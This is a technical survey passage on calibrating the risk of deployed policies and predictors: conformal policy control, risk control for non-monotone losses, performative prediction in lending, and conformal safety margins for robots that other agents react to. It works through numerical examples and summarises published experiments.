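Conformal policy control makes the selection part of the calibration. It starts from a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose risk is known to be at most $\alpha$, and an optimized policy $\pi_t$, which may come from any training method. For a number $\beta>0$, the constrained policy is

$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\big(\pi_t(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

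Clipping limits how far the likelihood ratio between the optimized and safe policies can raise the probability of an action. A small clipping bound $\beta$ recovers the safe policy, and a large one recovers the optimized policy.

Suppose a careful action never causes harm and a bold action causes harm half the time. The safe policy chooses them with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and the optimized policy with (0.3, 0.7), so their risks are 0.10 and 0.35. Clip each of the optimized policy's probabilities at $\beta$ times the safe policy's, then divide by the sum. At $\beta=1$, the clipped values are 0.3 and 0.2, which gives probabilities (0.6, 0.4) and a risk of 0.2. At $\beta=2$, they are 0.3 and 0.4, which gives (0.43, 0.57) and a risk of about 0.29.

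In practice the user does not know the harm rates and must estimate the risk from the safe policy's record. Let $\ell_i$ be the observed losses, at most $B$, and let $w_i(\beta)$ be the likelihood ratio $\pi_t/\pi_0$ for case $i$, clipped at $\beta$. In the first round, the adjusted estimate is

$$\hat R(\beta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i(\beta)\,\ell_i+w_{\max}(\beta)\,B}{\sum_i w_i(\beta)+w_{\max}(\beta)}.$$

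The terms with $w_{\max}$ account for the worst case, in which the next action has the largest possible weight and loss. Calibration starts at the most cautious value of $\beta$, raises it step by step, and stops at the last value before the estimate exceeds $\alpha$.

The table applies this to 100 cases from the safe policy, which took 80 careful actions and 20 bold ones. Harm occurred in 10 of the bold cases.

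| $\beta$ | Probabilities (careful, bold) | True risk | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.100 | 0.109 |
| 0.88 | (0.63, 0.37) | 0.185 | 0.200 |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.200 | 0.216 |
| 2 | (0.43, 0.57) | 0.286 | 0.306 |
| 3.5 | (0.30, 0.70) | 0.350 | 0.372 |

For a tolerance of 0.2, the search stops at $\beta=0.88$, and the true risk is 0.185. In a different sample, with harm in only 8 of the 20 bold cases, the search would stop at $\beta=1.25$, with a true risk of 0.227. With harm in 12, it would stop at $\beta=0.68$, with a true risk of 0.156. The guarantee applies to the average risk over such samples.

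The safe policy's true risk must also be somewhat below the tolerance. If the tolerance were 0.10, exactly the safe policy's true risk, the adjusted estimate of 0.109 would exceed it at the first step. The method would then deploy the safe policy, which the theorem assumes does not happen. The user can check this assumption before deploying anything.

Sampling from the constrained policy does not require its normalizing constant. The system draws an action from the optimized policy and accepts it with probability $\min(1,\beta\pi_0/\pi_t)$, and tries again after a rejection. At $\beta=1$ it always accepts the careful action and accepts the bold one with probability 2/7, so half of all proposals pass, in the right proportions. For small $\beta$, drawing from the safe policy wastes fewer proposals. Rejection sampling also works for language models, because the probability of a text is the product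 of the probabilities of its tokens. (Estimating the risk still requires an estimate of the constant in later rounds.)

A common alternative is to penalize an optimized policy for diverging from a reference policy. The strength of the penalty has no fixed relation to a failure rate, so the user has to find a suitable value by trial and error. Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues described in 2019, start from a stated limit on harm and return a solution only if the evidence shows with high probability that it meets the limit. Prinster and colleagues point out that such an algorithm can certify its own solution but cannot make someone else's unsafe policy safer.

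### Losses that can rise with caution

The order of the search matters because risk may rise and then fall as $\beta$ increases. With a third action added to the example, the safe policy is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the optimized policy is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Only the second action causes harm, and it does so half the time. The risk is 0.05 under the safe policy, 0.20 at $\beta=2$ and 0.10 under the optimized policy. With a tolerance of 0.15 and no sampling error, the search stops at $\beta=0.75$, although all values above $\beta\approx3.7$ would also be acceptable. Stopping early loses this possible gain, but it avoids scanning the whole range for a value that passes by luck.

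The same problem arises in conformal risk control when a loss can rise with the control parameter $\lambda$, a case the standard proof does not cover. The claim filter described earlier can have this problem if its loss is the share of false claims among those it keeps. If one of four remaining claims is false, the share is 25%, and a stricter threshold that deletes one true claim raises it to 33%.

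Prinster and colleagues therefore choose the least cautious $\lambda$ for which the adjusted average loss is at most $\alpha$ there and at every more cautious value. For exchangeable data they prove that

$$\mathbb E[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)]\le\alpha+K\epsilon.$$

Here $K$ limits how fast each loss can change with $\lambda$, and $\epsilon$ limits the average change in $\hat\lambda$ when one example replaces another. The most cautious setting must always have a loss of at most $\alpha$. If $K$ is known, the user can lower the target far enough to make up for the extra term. (*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* uses a different form of stability, and neither result contains the other.)

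The extra term cannot simply be dropped. Prinster and colleagues construct three losses for which the search fails every time without it. For a target of 0.20 and a maximum loss of 0.30, the losses are:

| Example | Setting 1 (boldest) | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 (safest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

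Two of the examples are used for calibration and the other is the new case. A setting passes if the average of the two calibration losses and 0.30 is at most 0.20, so the two losses can total at most 0.30. If the first example is the new case, every setting passes and the method picks setting 1. If the second is the new case, the search stops at setting 2, and if the third is, it stops at setting 3. The new loss is 0.30 each time, so the expected loss is 0.30 instead of 0.20. This happens because the example missing from calibration is always the one that would have stopped the search earlier.

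### What the policy guarantee requires

For conformal policy control, the corresponding theorem is

$$\mathbb E[L_t]\le\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the average relative change in the selected $\beta$ when one calibration case replaces another. No smoothness assumption about the outside world is necessary. Clipping ensures that raising $\beta$ by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most 1%, whatever the harms are.

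The stability term can still be noticeable in small samples. In the two-action example, if one of the ten harmful cases had turned out harmless, the selected $\beta$ would have been 1.03 instead of 0.88, or 17% higher. Most replacements would change $\beta$ much less. If the average change were 4%, the bound would be $0.2+0.8\times0.04=0.232$. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, one fewer harmful case would change $\beta$ by 1.7%.

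The theorem also requires exact weights. In the first round, all calibration cases come from the safe policy, and the exact weights for a given $\beta$ are simple likelihood ratios. In later rounds they are sums over all orderings of the data. The practical algorithm instead treats the past data as draws from one mixture of the past policies. If 100 cases come from the policy (0.8, 0.2) and another 100 from (0.6, 0.4), the mixture is (0.7, 0.3), and a candidate policy that chooses the bold action with probability 0.4 gives it weight $0.4/0.3\approx1.33$. This approximation ignores that the first round's results determined the second policy. The algorithm also estimates $w_{\max}$ from a sample of actions, which may miss the one with the largest weight. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) points out that no theorem relates the mixture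 weights to the exact ones, so the evidence for the practical algorithm beyond the first round is experimental.

### Experiments on answers, active learning and sequence design

Prinster and colleagues tested their risk control for non-monotone losses by filtering false claims out of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. GPT-4o first split the answers into claims. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims stayed at or below its target for every tolerance tested. The filter kept at least as many true claims as *Learn then Test* or standard risk control with artificially monotone losses, and often many more. However, the share of false claims in a single answer jumps whenever the filter removes a claim, so this loss does not meet the theorem's smoothness condition. The data were also exchangeable, so the experiment did not test the control of a policy.

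In the active-learning experiments, a model chose which records to learn from next, favouring those with the most uncertain predictions. The data covered robot arms, aircraft wing noise and health-care use. The researchers classed records as infeasible if they departed from the main pattern of variation among the inputs, so the most informative records were the most likely to break the constraint. With a tolerance of 20%, the controlled policies kept the rate of infeasible choices at its target while prediction error fell, in some cases below that of the uncontrolled policy.

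The harder task was sequence design, which involved improving strings of 32 symbols as scored by a synthetic function that imitates the structure of biomolecular design problems. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed the changes, and the researchers retrained it on the results after each round. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Conformal policy control kept that share near the chosen tolerance, and the sequences still improved.

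Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because fewer evaluations were wasted. This is encouraging for search, but a 60% failure rate is tolerable only when a failure does no more harm than wasting an evaluation. The result does not show that strict limits can be imposed without making the sequences worse.

A fourth experiment compared the method with a standard optimizer that learns the constraint from data. The optimizer's violation rate was well above the 40% tolerance at all three levels of randomness tested. Adding conformal policy control brought the rate well below 40% with similar or slightly better rewards. The method can therefore work on top of existing optimizers instead of replacing them. The constraints in all the policy experiments were synthetic.

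### A bound for the policy actually deployed

Control in expectation allows some calibration samples to produce a policy whose risk is too high, such as the 0.227 in the example. Guo and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee, that in each round the deployed policy's risk exceeds $\alpha$ with probability at most $\delta$.

They first replace the sum over orderings with a calculation that takes seconds. They form a table with one row per round and one column per case, where each entry is the probability that the round's policy gives to the action in that case. The Sinkhorn algorithm then rescales the rows and columns in turn until every row and every column adds up to one. The last row belongs to the candidate policy, and its entries are the weights.

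With two cases, one can compare the Sinkhorn algorithm's result with the exact weights. Suppose the first policy chose the careful action with probability 0.8 and the bold action with probability 0.2, the candidate policy's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the data contain one action of each kind. The order careful–bold has probability $0.8\times0.4=0.32$, and the reverse order has probability $0.2\times0.6=0.12$. The exact probability that the bold action came from the candidate policy is therefore $0.32/(0.32+0.12)\approx0.73$, while the Sinkhorn algorithm gives 0.62.

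The error shrinks quickly with more data. Guo and colleagues held the learned policies fixed on a breast-cancer dataset with 70 and 80 cases, and found a total variation distance of about 0.001 between the exact and approximate weights. Estimates of the share of missed cancers still differed by about 7% in relative terms (2.4% against 2.6% with 70 cases). In a smaller test with five rounds of ten cases, they relearned the policies for every ordering, and the distance was 0.0013. They also give a formula for widening the safety margin to cover a known weight error, which adds about 2 percentage points for an error of 0.0013 and 2,000 bootstrap draws. But the user needs an upper bound on the error for every candidate policy, and nobody can compute the exact weights to check that bound when the history is long.

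The next step is to allow for sampling error in all the candidates at once. Let $\hat\ell(\lambda)$ be the weighted risk estimate for candidate $\lambda$, with the unknown new loss again set to $B$. The method multiplies each case's contribution $p_i(\lambda)(L_i-\hat\ell(\lambda))$ by an independent standard normal number $\zeta_i$, adds up the results, and records the largest sum over all candidates:

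$$T^*=\max_\lambda\sum_i\zeta_i\,p_i(\lambda)\big(L_i-\hat\ell(\lambda)\big).$$

Repeating this with new random numbers shows how far the worst underestimate is likely to fall below the true risk. The $1-\delta$ quantile of $T^*$ is the safety margin. The user may deploy any candidate whose estimated risk plus this margin is at most $\alpha$, and returns to the safe policy if none qualifies. Because the margin covers all candidates simultaneously, choosing among those that pass does not reintroduce the optimizer's curse.

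In the two-action example with $\delta=0.1$ and candidates up to $\beta=1$, the margin is about 7 points. The largest $\beta$ that passes is then about 0.47, with a true risk of 0.12, compared with $\beta=0.88$ and a true risk of 0.185 under control in expectation. Adding bolder candidates increases the common margin. Including the fully optimized policy, whose estimate is very noisy, raises it to more than 10 points, and no candidate passes. It therefore helps to exclude candidates that are clearly too bold before looking at the data.

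In the experiments, the required share of runs stayed below the risk limit. In one test, a language model could answer safety questions or abstain, with a target error rate of 10% among the questions it answered. The calibration data accumulated over 11 versions of the model. *Learn then Test*, which ignored the change of policy, met the target when the history started with 512 or 1,024 cases from the first version. With 4,096 cases, it exceeded the target in later rounds because the additional old data made the calibration less relevant. The new method stayed below the target with all three histories, but it answered fewer questions correctly than less cautious methods. The versions came from a fixed training run, so the policy changed during this test, but not in response to the results.

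The guarantee is asymptotic, which means the probability of exceeding $\alpha$ is at most $\delta$ in the limit of infinitely many observations. The proof assumes a fixed finite list of candidates, a minimum probability for every action under every policy, and unchanging distributions of contexts and losses. The policies must also stabilize, so that their average squared distance from some reference policy goes to zero. Safe exploration is hardest in the early rounds, when there is little data and the policies change quickly. The probability also applies to each round separately, so over 50 rounds with $\delta=0.1$, about five policies could exceed $\alpha$ even if the guarantee held exactly.

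### Controlling the long-run average

Conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops the requirement that each policy be safe. It extends adaptive conformal inference from prediction sets to decisions. In a simple version, a number $c_t$ sets how cautiously a robot acts, and each observed loss $L_t$ changes it:

$$c_{t+1}=c_t+\eta\,(L_t-\alpha).$$

The method needs a level of caution that is known to bring the loss down to the target eventually. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, never exceed $\alpha$ once $c_t$ reaches 1, and $c_1=0$. Then $c_t$ cannot rise much above 1, so adding up the updates gives a bound on the total excess loss, as in the proof for adaptive conformal inference. With $\eta=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.2$, this total is at most 21. The average loss is therefore at most 41% after 100 decisions and at most 20.2% after 10,000.

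This guarantee holds for any sequence of events, including changing contexts, and requires no action probabilities or permutation weights. But the user must observe the loss after each decision and accept that early decisions may be much riskier than the target. The rule also makes the robot less cautious after every harmless decision until some harm occurs, which may be acceptable for minor delays in a warehouse but not for collisions with people. By comparison, conformal policy control limits the expected loss from the first deployment onward if its assumptions hold.

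### The open question over many rounds

No method yet gives computable, finite-sample, high-probability control over many rounds without wasting a lot of data. When contexts are stable, the user can get this control wastefully by calibrating each round only on fresh cases from the currently deployed policy and keeping those cases out of the training of the next candidates. Given the past, these cases are independent draws from a known policy, so ordinary likelihood ratios and a standard concentration inequality are enough to provide the guarantee.

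Using fresh data in every round requires many cases. Suppose each of 50 rounds has 20 candidates, likelihood ratios are at most 2, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the total failure probability is 5%. If that probability is divided equally over all 1,000 comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 7,900 fresh cases per round for a margin of 5 percentage points, or nearly 400,000 in total. Reusing old data would reduce the number, but it brings back the dependence between rounds that permutation weights are meant to handle. An efficient solution would need either exact weights that are quick to compute or a limit on the approximation error that the user can verify. It would also need a bound on sampling error that does not rely on the policies stabilizing.

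The weights for policies do not correct for changes in the contexts, because the distribution of contexts cancels only when it is the same in every round. Suppose the bold action causes harm in 20% of easy contexts and 80% of hard ones, and both kinds are equally common during calibration. If every context then becomes hard, the risk of the policy (0.6, 0.4) rises from 20% to 32%. The risk of the safe policy, which serves as the fallback, rises from 10% to 16% and exceeds a tolerance of 15%. The user knows the action probabilities exactly but would have to estimate the shift in contexts from data, with the same loss of finite-sample guarantees as for any estimated likelihood ratio. If people change their behaviour in response to the policy, the harm rates can also change, and weights based on action probabilities do not correct for this either.

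## Calibrating when people or other agents respond to the deployed system

People may adapt to a deployed system, which changes the effects of its actions. For example, loan applicants learn what a lender rewards, and pedestrians step aside for a car that drives boldly. A performative shift is a change in the population caused by deploying the predictor. The name comes from performative prediction, a framework Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020.

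### How a lending rule changes its own data

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives the example of a bank that lends to everyone whose credit rating, between 0 and 1, is at least some cutoff. Let the outcome be whether a person keeps up with their debts over the next year. A loan can make this more likely by providing cash in an emergency, or less likely by adding to what the person owes.

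Suppose a loan changes an applicant's probability of the outcome by 10 percentage points, and the bank lowers its cutoff from 0.6 to 0.5. Outcomes change only for people with ratings between the two cutoffs. If ratings are spread evenly over the scale, these people are 10% of applicants, and the total variation distance between the old and new populations is $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. Likelihood-ratio weights for covariate shift would not correct for this, because they adjust for changes in the inputs, and here only the outcomes have changed.

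The distribution map $D$ assigns to each predictor $f$ the distribution $D(f)$ of inputs and outcomes that follows from deploying it. The map is $L$-sensitive if, for any two predictors,

$$d_{TV}\big(D(f),D(g)\big)\le L\,d(f,g),$$

where $d(f,g)$ is a chosen distance between predictors. For the bank, this is the difference between two cutoffs, and $L$ is the effect of a loan times the highest density of ratings. It is 0.1 in the example, but would be 0.5 if ratings bunched up to five times that density.

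Applicants can also change their inputs. Suppose a feature has weight $w$ in the lender's formula, and raising it by $u$ is worth $wu$ to an applicant and costs $cu^2$. The applicant does best with $u=w/(2c)$. At $w=1$, this is 0.1 if $c=5$ and 1 if $c=0.5$, so features that are easier to change shift more. $L$ also depends on how spread out applicants' features are, because if many applicants have nearly identical features, even a small move by all of them is a large change in total variation.

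Retraining after each reaction may lead to a predictor that needs no further change. Suppose a bank bases its interest rates on a forecast $\theta$ of the default rate, and higher rates cause more defaults, so that the actual default rate is $0.05+0.5\,\theta$. A forecast of 5% leads to 7.5% defaults. Updating the forecast to 7.5% leads to 8.75%, the next update leads to 9.4%, and the sequence approaches 10%. A forecast of 10% is correct for the population it creates. It is performatively stable, meaning that no other predictor has a lower expected loss on the distribution that the stable predictor induces. The bank might still earn more with a different forecast, because that would create a different population.

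### Relaxing a threshold in small steps

*Learn then Test* can certify a setting for the population that supplied the calibration data, but deploying that setting may change the population. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by starting from a setting that is safe however people react, then relaxing it in steps.

As before, a higher control parameter $\lambda$ means more caution. Let $R(\lambda,\lambda')$ be the expected loss of setting $\lambda'$ in the population that follows from deploying $\lambda$. After deploying $\lambda_{t-1}$ and collecting $n$ new cases, the method moves to the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

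$$\hat R_n(\lambda_{t-1},\lambda)+c+\tau\,(\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda)\le\alpha.$$

Here $\hat R_n$ is the average loss on the new cases, $c$ allows for sampling error, and the last term allows for people's reaction to the step. If no smaller setting passes, $\lambda$ does not change.

The user must know an upper limit on the strength of the reaction. Let $\gamma$ be a number such that changing the deployed setting by some amount moves the distribution of losses, for any fixed $\lambda'$, by at most $\gamma$ times that amount in Wasserstein distance. The average loss then changes by no more than this either. If $\tau\ge\gamma$ and the sampling error is within $c$,

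$$R(\lambda_t,\lambda_t)\le R(\lambda_{t-1},\lambda_t)+\gamma(\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda_t)\le\alpha.$$

Suppose the target is 0.3, the current setting is 0.8, $c=0.03$ and $\tau=1$. If a setting of 0.7 has a loss of 0.12 on current applicants, the total is $0.12+0.03+0.10=0.25$, which passes. A setting of 0.65 with a loss of 0.14 gives 0.32 and fails. After deploying the new setting, the user collects new data and the allowance for the reaction starts again from zero. Jumping directly from 0.8 to 0.5 would need an allowance of 0.3, which would use up the whole target.

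With probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting along the way has a risk of at most $\alpha$, both before and after the population reacts to it. The final setting is also not needlessly cautious, because its risk is at least $\alpha-\Delta\alpha$. The user chooses $\Delta\alpha$, and the method stops once its steps are smaller than $(\Delta\alpha-2c)/(2\tau)$. The theorem requires a loss that is continuous in $\lambda$, never increases as the setting becomes more cautious, and is zero at the safest setting.

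Li and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of credit records. A model predicted each applicant's probability of a serious delinquency, and the lender automatically accepted those below a limit and sent the rest to a human reviewer. In the simulated reaction, applicants lowered their predicted probability by 0.3 whenever that was enough to get accepted. The risk was the share of all applicants who were accepted automatically and later became delinquent, with a target of 30% and 2,000 applicants per step. (Half the people in the sample were delinquent, so the target allowed the lender to accept 60% of them, which is very loose.)

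The measured $\gamma$ was at most 1.38. When $\tau$ was at least that large, the final risk met its target, as the theorem predicts. It also met the target when $\tau$ was 0.5, 0.8 and 1, which suggests that the worst-case allowance was larger than needed here. Larger values of $\tau$ made the steps smaller and the process longer.

Another experiment controlled the average of the worst 10% of losses. The theorem then requires $\tau\ge10\gamma$, because a change in the whole distribution can fall entirely within its worst tenth. Only 6.4% of applicants were delinquent, so most cases gave no information about large losses, and Li and colleagues used 10,000 applicants per step. Every run ended within the permitted range of risk.

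In these experiments, the researchers specified how people would react, so they could measure $\gamma$. A real lender would have to set $\tau$ from knowledge of the field. The method also never returns to a more cautious setting, so it doesn't respond if defaults rise for an unrelated reason, such as a recession. And it assumes that the population depends only on the current setting. Brown and colleagues (2022) study performative prediction when the population also depends on earlier deployments.

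### Coverage at a stable predictor

Mahrous and Di Pietro ask for prediction sets that cover the population at equilibrium, $D(f^\star)$, where $f^\star$ is a stable predictor. Suppose retraining has produced a predictor $\hat f$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $f^\star$. The user deploys $\hat f$, collects fresh calibration data from $D(\hat f)$ and computes the usual threshold. Their transfer theorem states that

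$$\text{coverage under }D(f^\star)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-L\varepsilon.$$

The fresh cases and a new case from $D(\hat f)$ are exchangeable, and $\hat f$ was fixed beforehand, so coverage under $D(\hat f)$ is at least $1-\alpha$.

(ii) For any threshold, coverage under $D(f^\star)$ is lower by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is at most $L\varepsilon$. Averaging over calibration samples gives the theorem.

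In the forecasting example, three rounds of retraining bring the forecast from 5% to 9.4%, about 0.6 points from the stable forecast. With $L=0.5$, calibrating at 9.4% lowers coverage at the stable forecast by at most about 0.3 points. In simulations with 2,000 calibration cases and five values of $L$, coverage depended almost entirely on $L\varepsilon$ as long as $L\varepsilon$ was at most 0.3, and coverage stayed above the bound.

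### Why feedback makes the equilibrium hard to predict

The theorem is useful only if the user can find a predictor close to equilibrium. When $L$ is at least 1, no method can guarantee valid and informative sets near equilibrium for every $L$-sensitive map. The proof uses two environments that look alike but have opposite equilibria.

Suppose that in one world the default rate is 0.05 percentage points above the forecast, capped at 99.95%, and in the other it is 0.05 percentage points below, with a floor of 0.05%. Both maps from forecast to default rate have $L=1$. The only stable forecast is 99.95% in the first world and 0.05% in the second. If the bank has no inputs that distinguish borrowers, the only informative set with 90% coverage at equilibrium is "default" in the first world and "no default" in the second.

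The default rates in the two worlds differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, or one default in 1,000 cases, whatever forecast the bank deploys. With 1,000 labels the bank cannot reliably tell the worlds apart, so it must either return both answers or risk giving the wrong one. More labels do not remove the problem, because for any number of labels there is a pair of worlds with a proportionally smaller difference. Maps with $L=1$ also count as $L$-sensitive for any larger $L$, so the result covers every $L\ge1$. When Mahrous and Di Pietro ran their own retraining method on such pairs with 5,000 labels or more, it returned both answers in more than 99.7% of runs.

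When $L<1$, the equilibrium is predictable, but small errors grow. If a forecast of $\theta$ leads to a default rate of $a+L\theta$, the stable forecast is $a/(1-L)$. An error of 0.1 points in $a$ then becomes an error of 0.2 points at equilibrium when $L=0.5$, and 1 point when $L=0.9$.

Suppose the bank wants to know if defaults at equilibrium will be below 10%, in which case the set "no default" has 90% coverage. To estimate the equilibrium rate with a standard error of half a point, it needs about 3,600 labels without feedback, 14,400 at $L=0.5$ and 360,000 at $L=0.9$, even if it knows $L$ exactly. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove the general version. In the worst case, and ignoring logarithmic factors, any informative method has an excess miss rate at equilibrium of at least order

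$$\frac{1}{(1-L)\sqrt n}.$$

The number of labels for a given accuracy therefore grows like $1/(1-L)^2$, which is 4 at $L=0.5$ and 100 at $L=0.9$.

The paper's simplest algorithm retrains repeatedly and calibrates on the last batch of data. Its proven bound grows like $1/(1-L)^3$, a factor of 1,000 at $L=0.9$. Another version averages the later predictors and gets the smaller bound if the loss is smooth and strongly convex. One step of that proof assumes that sampling errors have mean zero conditional on the whole course of retraining, even though those errors helped determine it. This assumption holds for a linear reaction like the one in the example, but not in general. Without it, the argument gives only the cubic bound.

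A simulation with a linear reaction supports the lower label requirement. Bringing the excess miss rate below 2 points took about $107/(1-L)^2+97$ labels for $L$ between 0 and 0.7, or about 200 without feedback ($L=0$), 525 at $L=0.5$ and 1,290 at $L=0.7$. Because of the constant term, feedback at $L=0.5$ multiplies the number of labels by about 2.6 instead of the theoretical 4.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also simulated strategic applicants on the credit dataset that Li and colleagues used. As manipulation became stronger, the coverage of intervals calibrated on the old data fell well below 90%. Retraining with fresh calibration kept coverage close to 90%, with wider intervals. The comparison did not test recalibrating on fresh data without seeking an equilibrium, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from recalibration alone.

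### What the limit at L = 1 rules out

The impossibility result concerns the population at equilibrium. Fresh calibration still covers the population that the current predictor has produced, for any $L$, as long as people do not react to the recalibration. In the two-world example, if the current forecast is 99%, about 99% of a fresh sample would default in both worlds, and the set "default" would be valid for current borrowers in both. In the second world, each retraining lowers the forecast by 0.05 percentage points, so the forecast would take nearly 2,000 rounds to reach the other end of its range. A bank that recalibrated after each round would notice the change long before then.

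Accurate probabilities are also still possible under this result. A forecast of 50% is within 0.05 points of the truth in both worlds, but no informative set has 90% coverage at that rate. The result is therefore compatible with a theorem by Perdomo (2025) that predicted probabilities can match observed frequencies across many subgroups under any strength of feedback.

The task is still possible for some systems with $L\ge1$. Suppose a loan changes the probability of keeping up with debts by 5 points, and ratings are so tightly clustered that their density reaches 25. Then $L=0.05\times25=1.25$. But no two cutoffs can produce populations more than 0.05 apart, so calibrating at any cutoff with a 95% target guarantees 90% coverage at every other cutoff, including the stable one.

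The value of $L$ also depends on the units. Measuring ratings from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 divides $L$ by 100, although the applicants are the same. In the two-world example, 1 is a natural boundary because the forecast is a probability and retraining sets it to the observed rate. For other predictors, a better guide is how much a change in the deployed predictor alters the next retrained one. The averaging algorithm requires a bound on this factor, $L$ times a constant that depends on the loss, to be below 1.

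Two assumptions also limit the positive results. Mahrous and Di Pietro treat $L$ as known, and their map depends on the predictor but not on its prediction sets. If a lender sends applicants with wide intervals to a human reviewer, applicants may react to the width itself. Computing a new threshold then changes the population that the calibration data came from, and step (i) of the transfer proof fails.

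Strategic conformal prediction, by Csillag and colleagues (2025), makes the prediction sets large enough for the population's worst plausible response, so it does not need to predict the equilibrium. This is safer when the response is unknown, but the sets may be much wider than the actual response requires.

### Safety margins for robots that others react to

In motion planning, the error bound affects how other agents behave. A self-driving car predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps a safety margin around it, based on past prediction errors. A narrower margin lets the car pass closer, and the pedestrian may then step further aside than pedestrians did in the calibration data.

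The method in *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) alternates between driving with the current safety margin and recalibrating the margin on the resulting trajectories. The process converges if a change in the margin always leads, through the agents' response and the recalibration, to a smaller change in the next margin. In simulations with two and three agents, success rates improved by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. The guarantee applies only once the process has converged, so it doesn't cover pedestrians the car meets before then.

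The convergence condition is also harder to satisfy than it may seem. Binny and Dixit assume that the calibrated quantile changes in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between trajectory distributions, and suggest a constant of at most 1. But suppose 90% of pedestrians follow the prediction exactly and 10% deviate by one metre, so the 90% quantile of the error is zero. If another 1% deviate by one metre, the distance is only 0.01 metres, but the quantile jumps to one metre.

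Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, provide a guarantee after every update. They assume that if the car's planned controls change by some amount, the pedestrian's path changes by at most $\beta$ times that amount, for the same underlying intentions. Let $q_j$ be the quantile of the prediction errors under the current plan $\pi_j$. The new margin must satisfy

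$$r_{j+1}\ \ge\ q_j+\beta\,\|\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\|.$$

The bound applies to each pedestrian separately, so any error that was at most $q_j$ under the old plan is at most $r_{j+1}$ under the new one. Suppose the initial margin is safe, the planner finds a route that respects the new margin, and the quantile is corrected slightly for sampling error. Then the next episode is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set.

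There is a circularity, because the new plan depends on the new margin. If the plan changes at most in proportion to the margin, the last term is at most $\kappa|r_{j+1}-r_j|$ for some $\kappa$. When the measured errors are below the current margin, the smallest safe choice is

$$r_{j+1}=\frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

With a current margin of 2 metres, $q_j=0.8$ and $\kappa=0.25$, the new margin is 1.04 metres. The margin shrinks by less than it otherwise could because the pedestrian may react to the car's new route. If $\kappa<1/3$ and some regularity conditions hold, the margin converges to a stable value as the calibration samples grow.

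In a simulated encounter between a car and a pedestrian, recalibrating with the extra term kept coverage at or above its 90% target throughout, as the margin started wide and settled at about 0.78. Without the term, coverage was near zero in the early episodes and recovered only after the margin had stabilised. A car that keeps far away hardly disturbs the pedestrian, so the measured errors are small and the next margin is too narrow for the closer route that follows.

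A test with a drone flying among five others was less informative about safety because no rule led to a collision, including those that ignored the other drones' reaction. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The margin fell from 8 metres to about 1, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. This test used $\kappa=0.6$, for which the theorem does not guarantee convergence.

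The assumption about $\beta$ is demanding. A pedestrian who waits for a car at 30 kilometres per hour might cross in front of one at 29. A tiny change in the plan then changes the pedestrian's path by several metres, and the $\beta$ needed to cover this would make the margin useless. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh et al., 2026) extends the same rule to feedback controllers, which respond to the system's current state. It guarantees that the system stays in a safe region for the whole episode with the chosen probability.

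*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies this approach to teams of robots whose errors depend on one another. It combines the errors of all robots of one type into a single score per mission, such as the fourth-smallest of five errors if one robot is allowed to fail. The errors can then be dependent within a mission, as long as the missions are independent. But 300 missions with five robots each provide 300 calibration points instead of 1,500.

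For drones carrying a shared load, Cherenson and Panagou derived the sensitivity from the controllers' equations and known limits on the disturbances. The derived bounds were 0.11 for light drones and 0.32 for heavy ones, and all measured changes were below them. After five updates, coverage was 99.9% and 96.1% against a target of 90%. For drones flying in formation around obstacles, they set the sensitivities to 9.4 and 10.3 instead of deriving them. Coverage again stayed above 90%. A version that did not account for the reaction fell below the target and had more collisions after the first update.

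With a sensitivity of 10, the formula above lets the margin shrink only one-eleventh of the way to the measured quantile at each update. Once the sensitivity reaches 1, no larger margin satisfies the rule, because each unit added to the margin requires at least one more to cover the reaction to it. If the measured errors then exceed the current margin, the method has to return to its initial, very cautious margin.

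### Estimating the reaction and covering the transition

All these guarantees need an upper limit on the strength of the reaction, and how to get one from deployment data is an open question. Comparing last month's population with this month's mixes the reaction with everything else that changed. A lender could instead use two settings simultaneously in different branches and compare the loss of one fixed rule on the two groups of applicants. This isolates the reaction if applicants don't switch branches or learn from each other.

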